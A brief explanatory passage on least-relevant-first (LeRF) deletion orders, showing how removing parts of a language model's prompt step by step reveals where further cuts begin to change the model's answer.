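A deletion order is most useful to someone who will remove parts one after another. For example, a developer may need to shorten a language model's prompt without yet knowing by how much. A LeRF order gives a version of the prompt for every length, and the model's outputs for these versions show where further cuts begin to change the answer.
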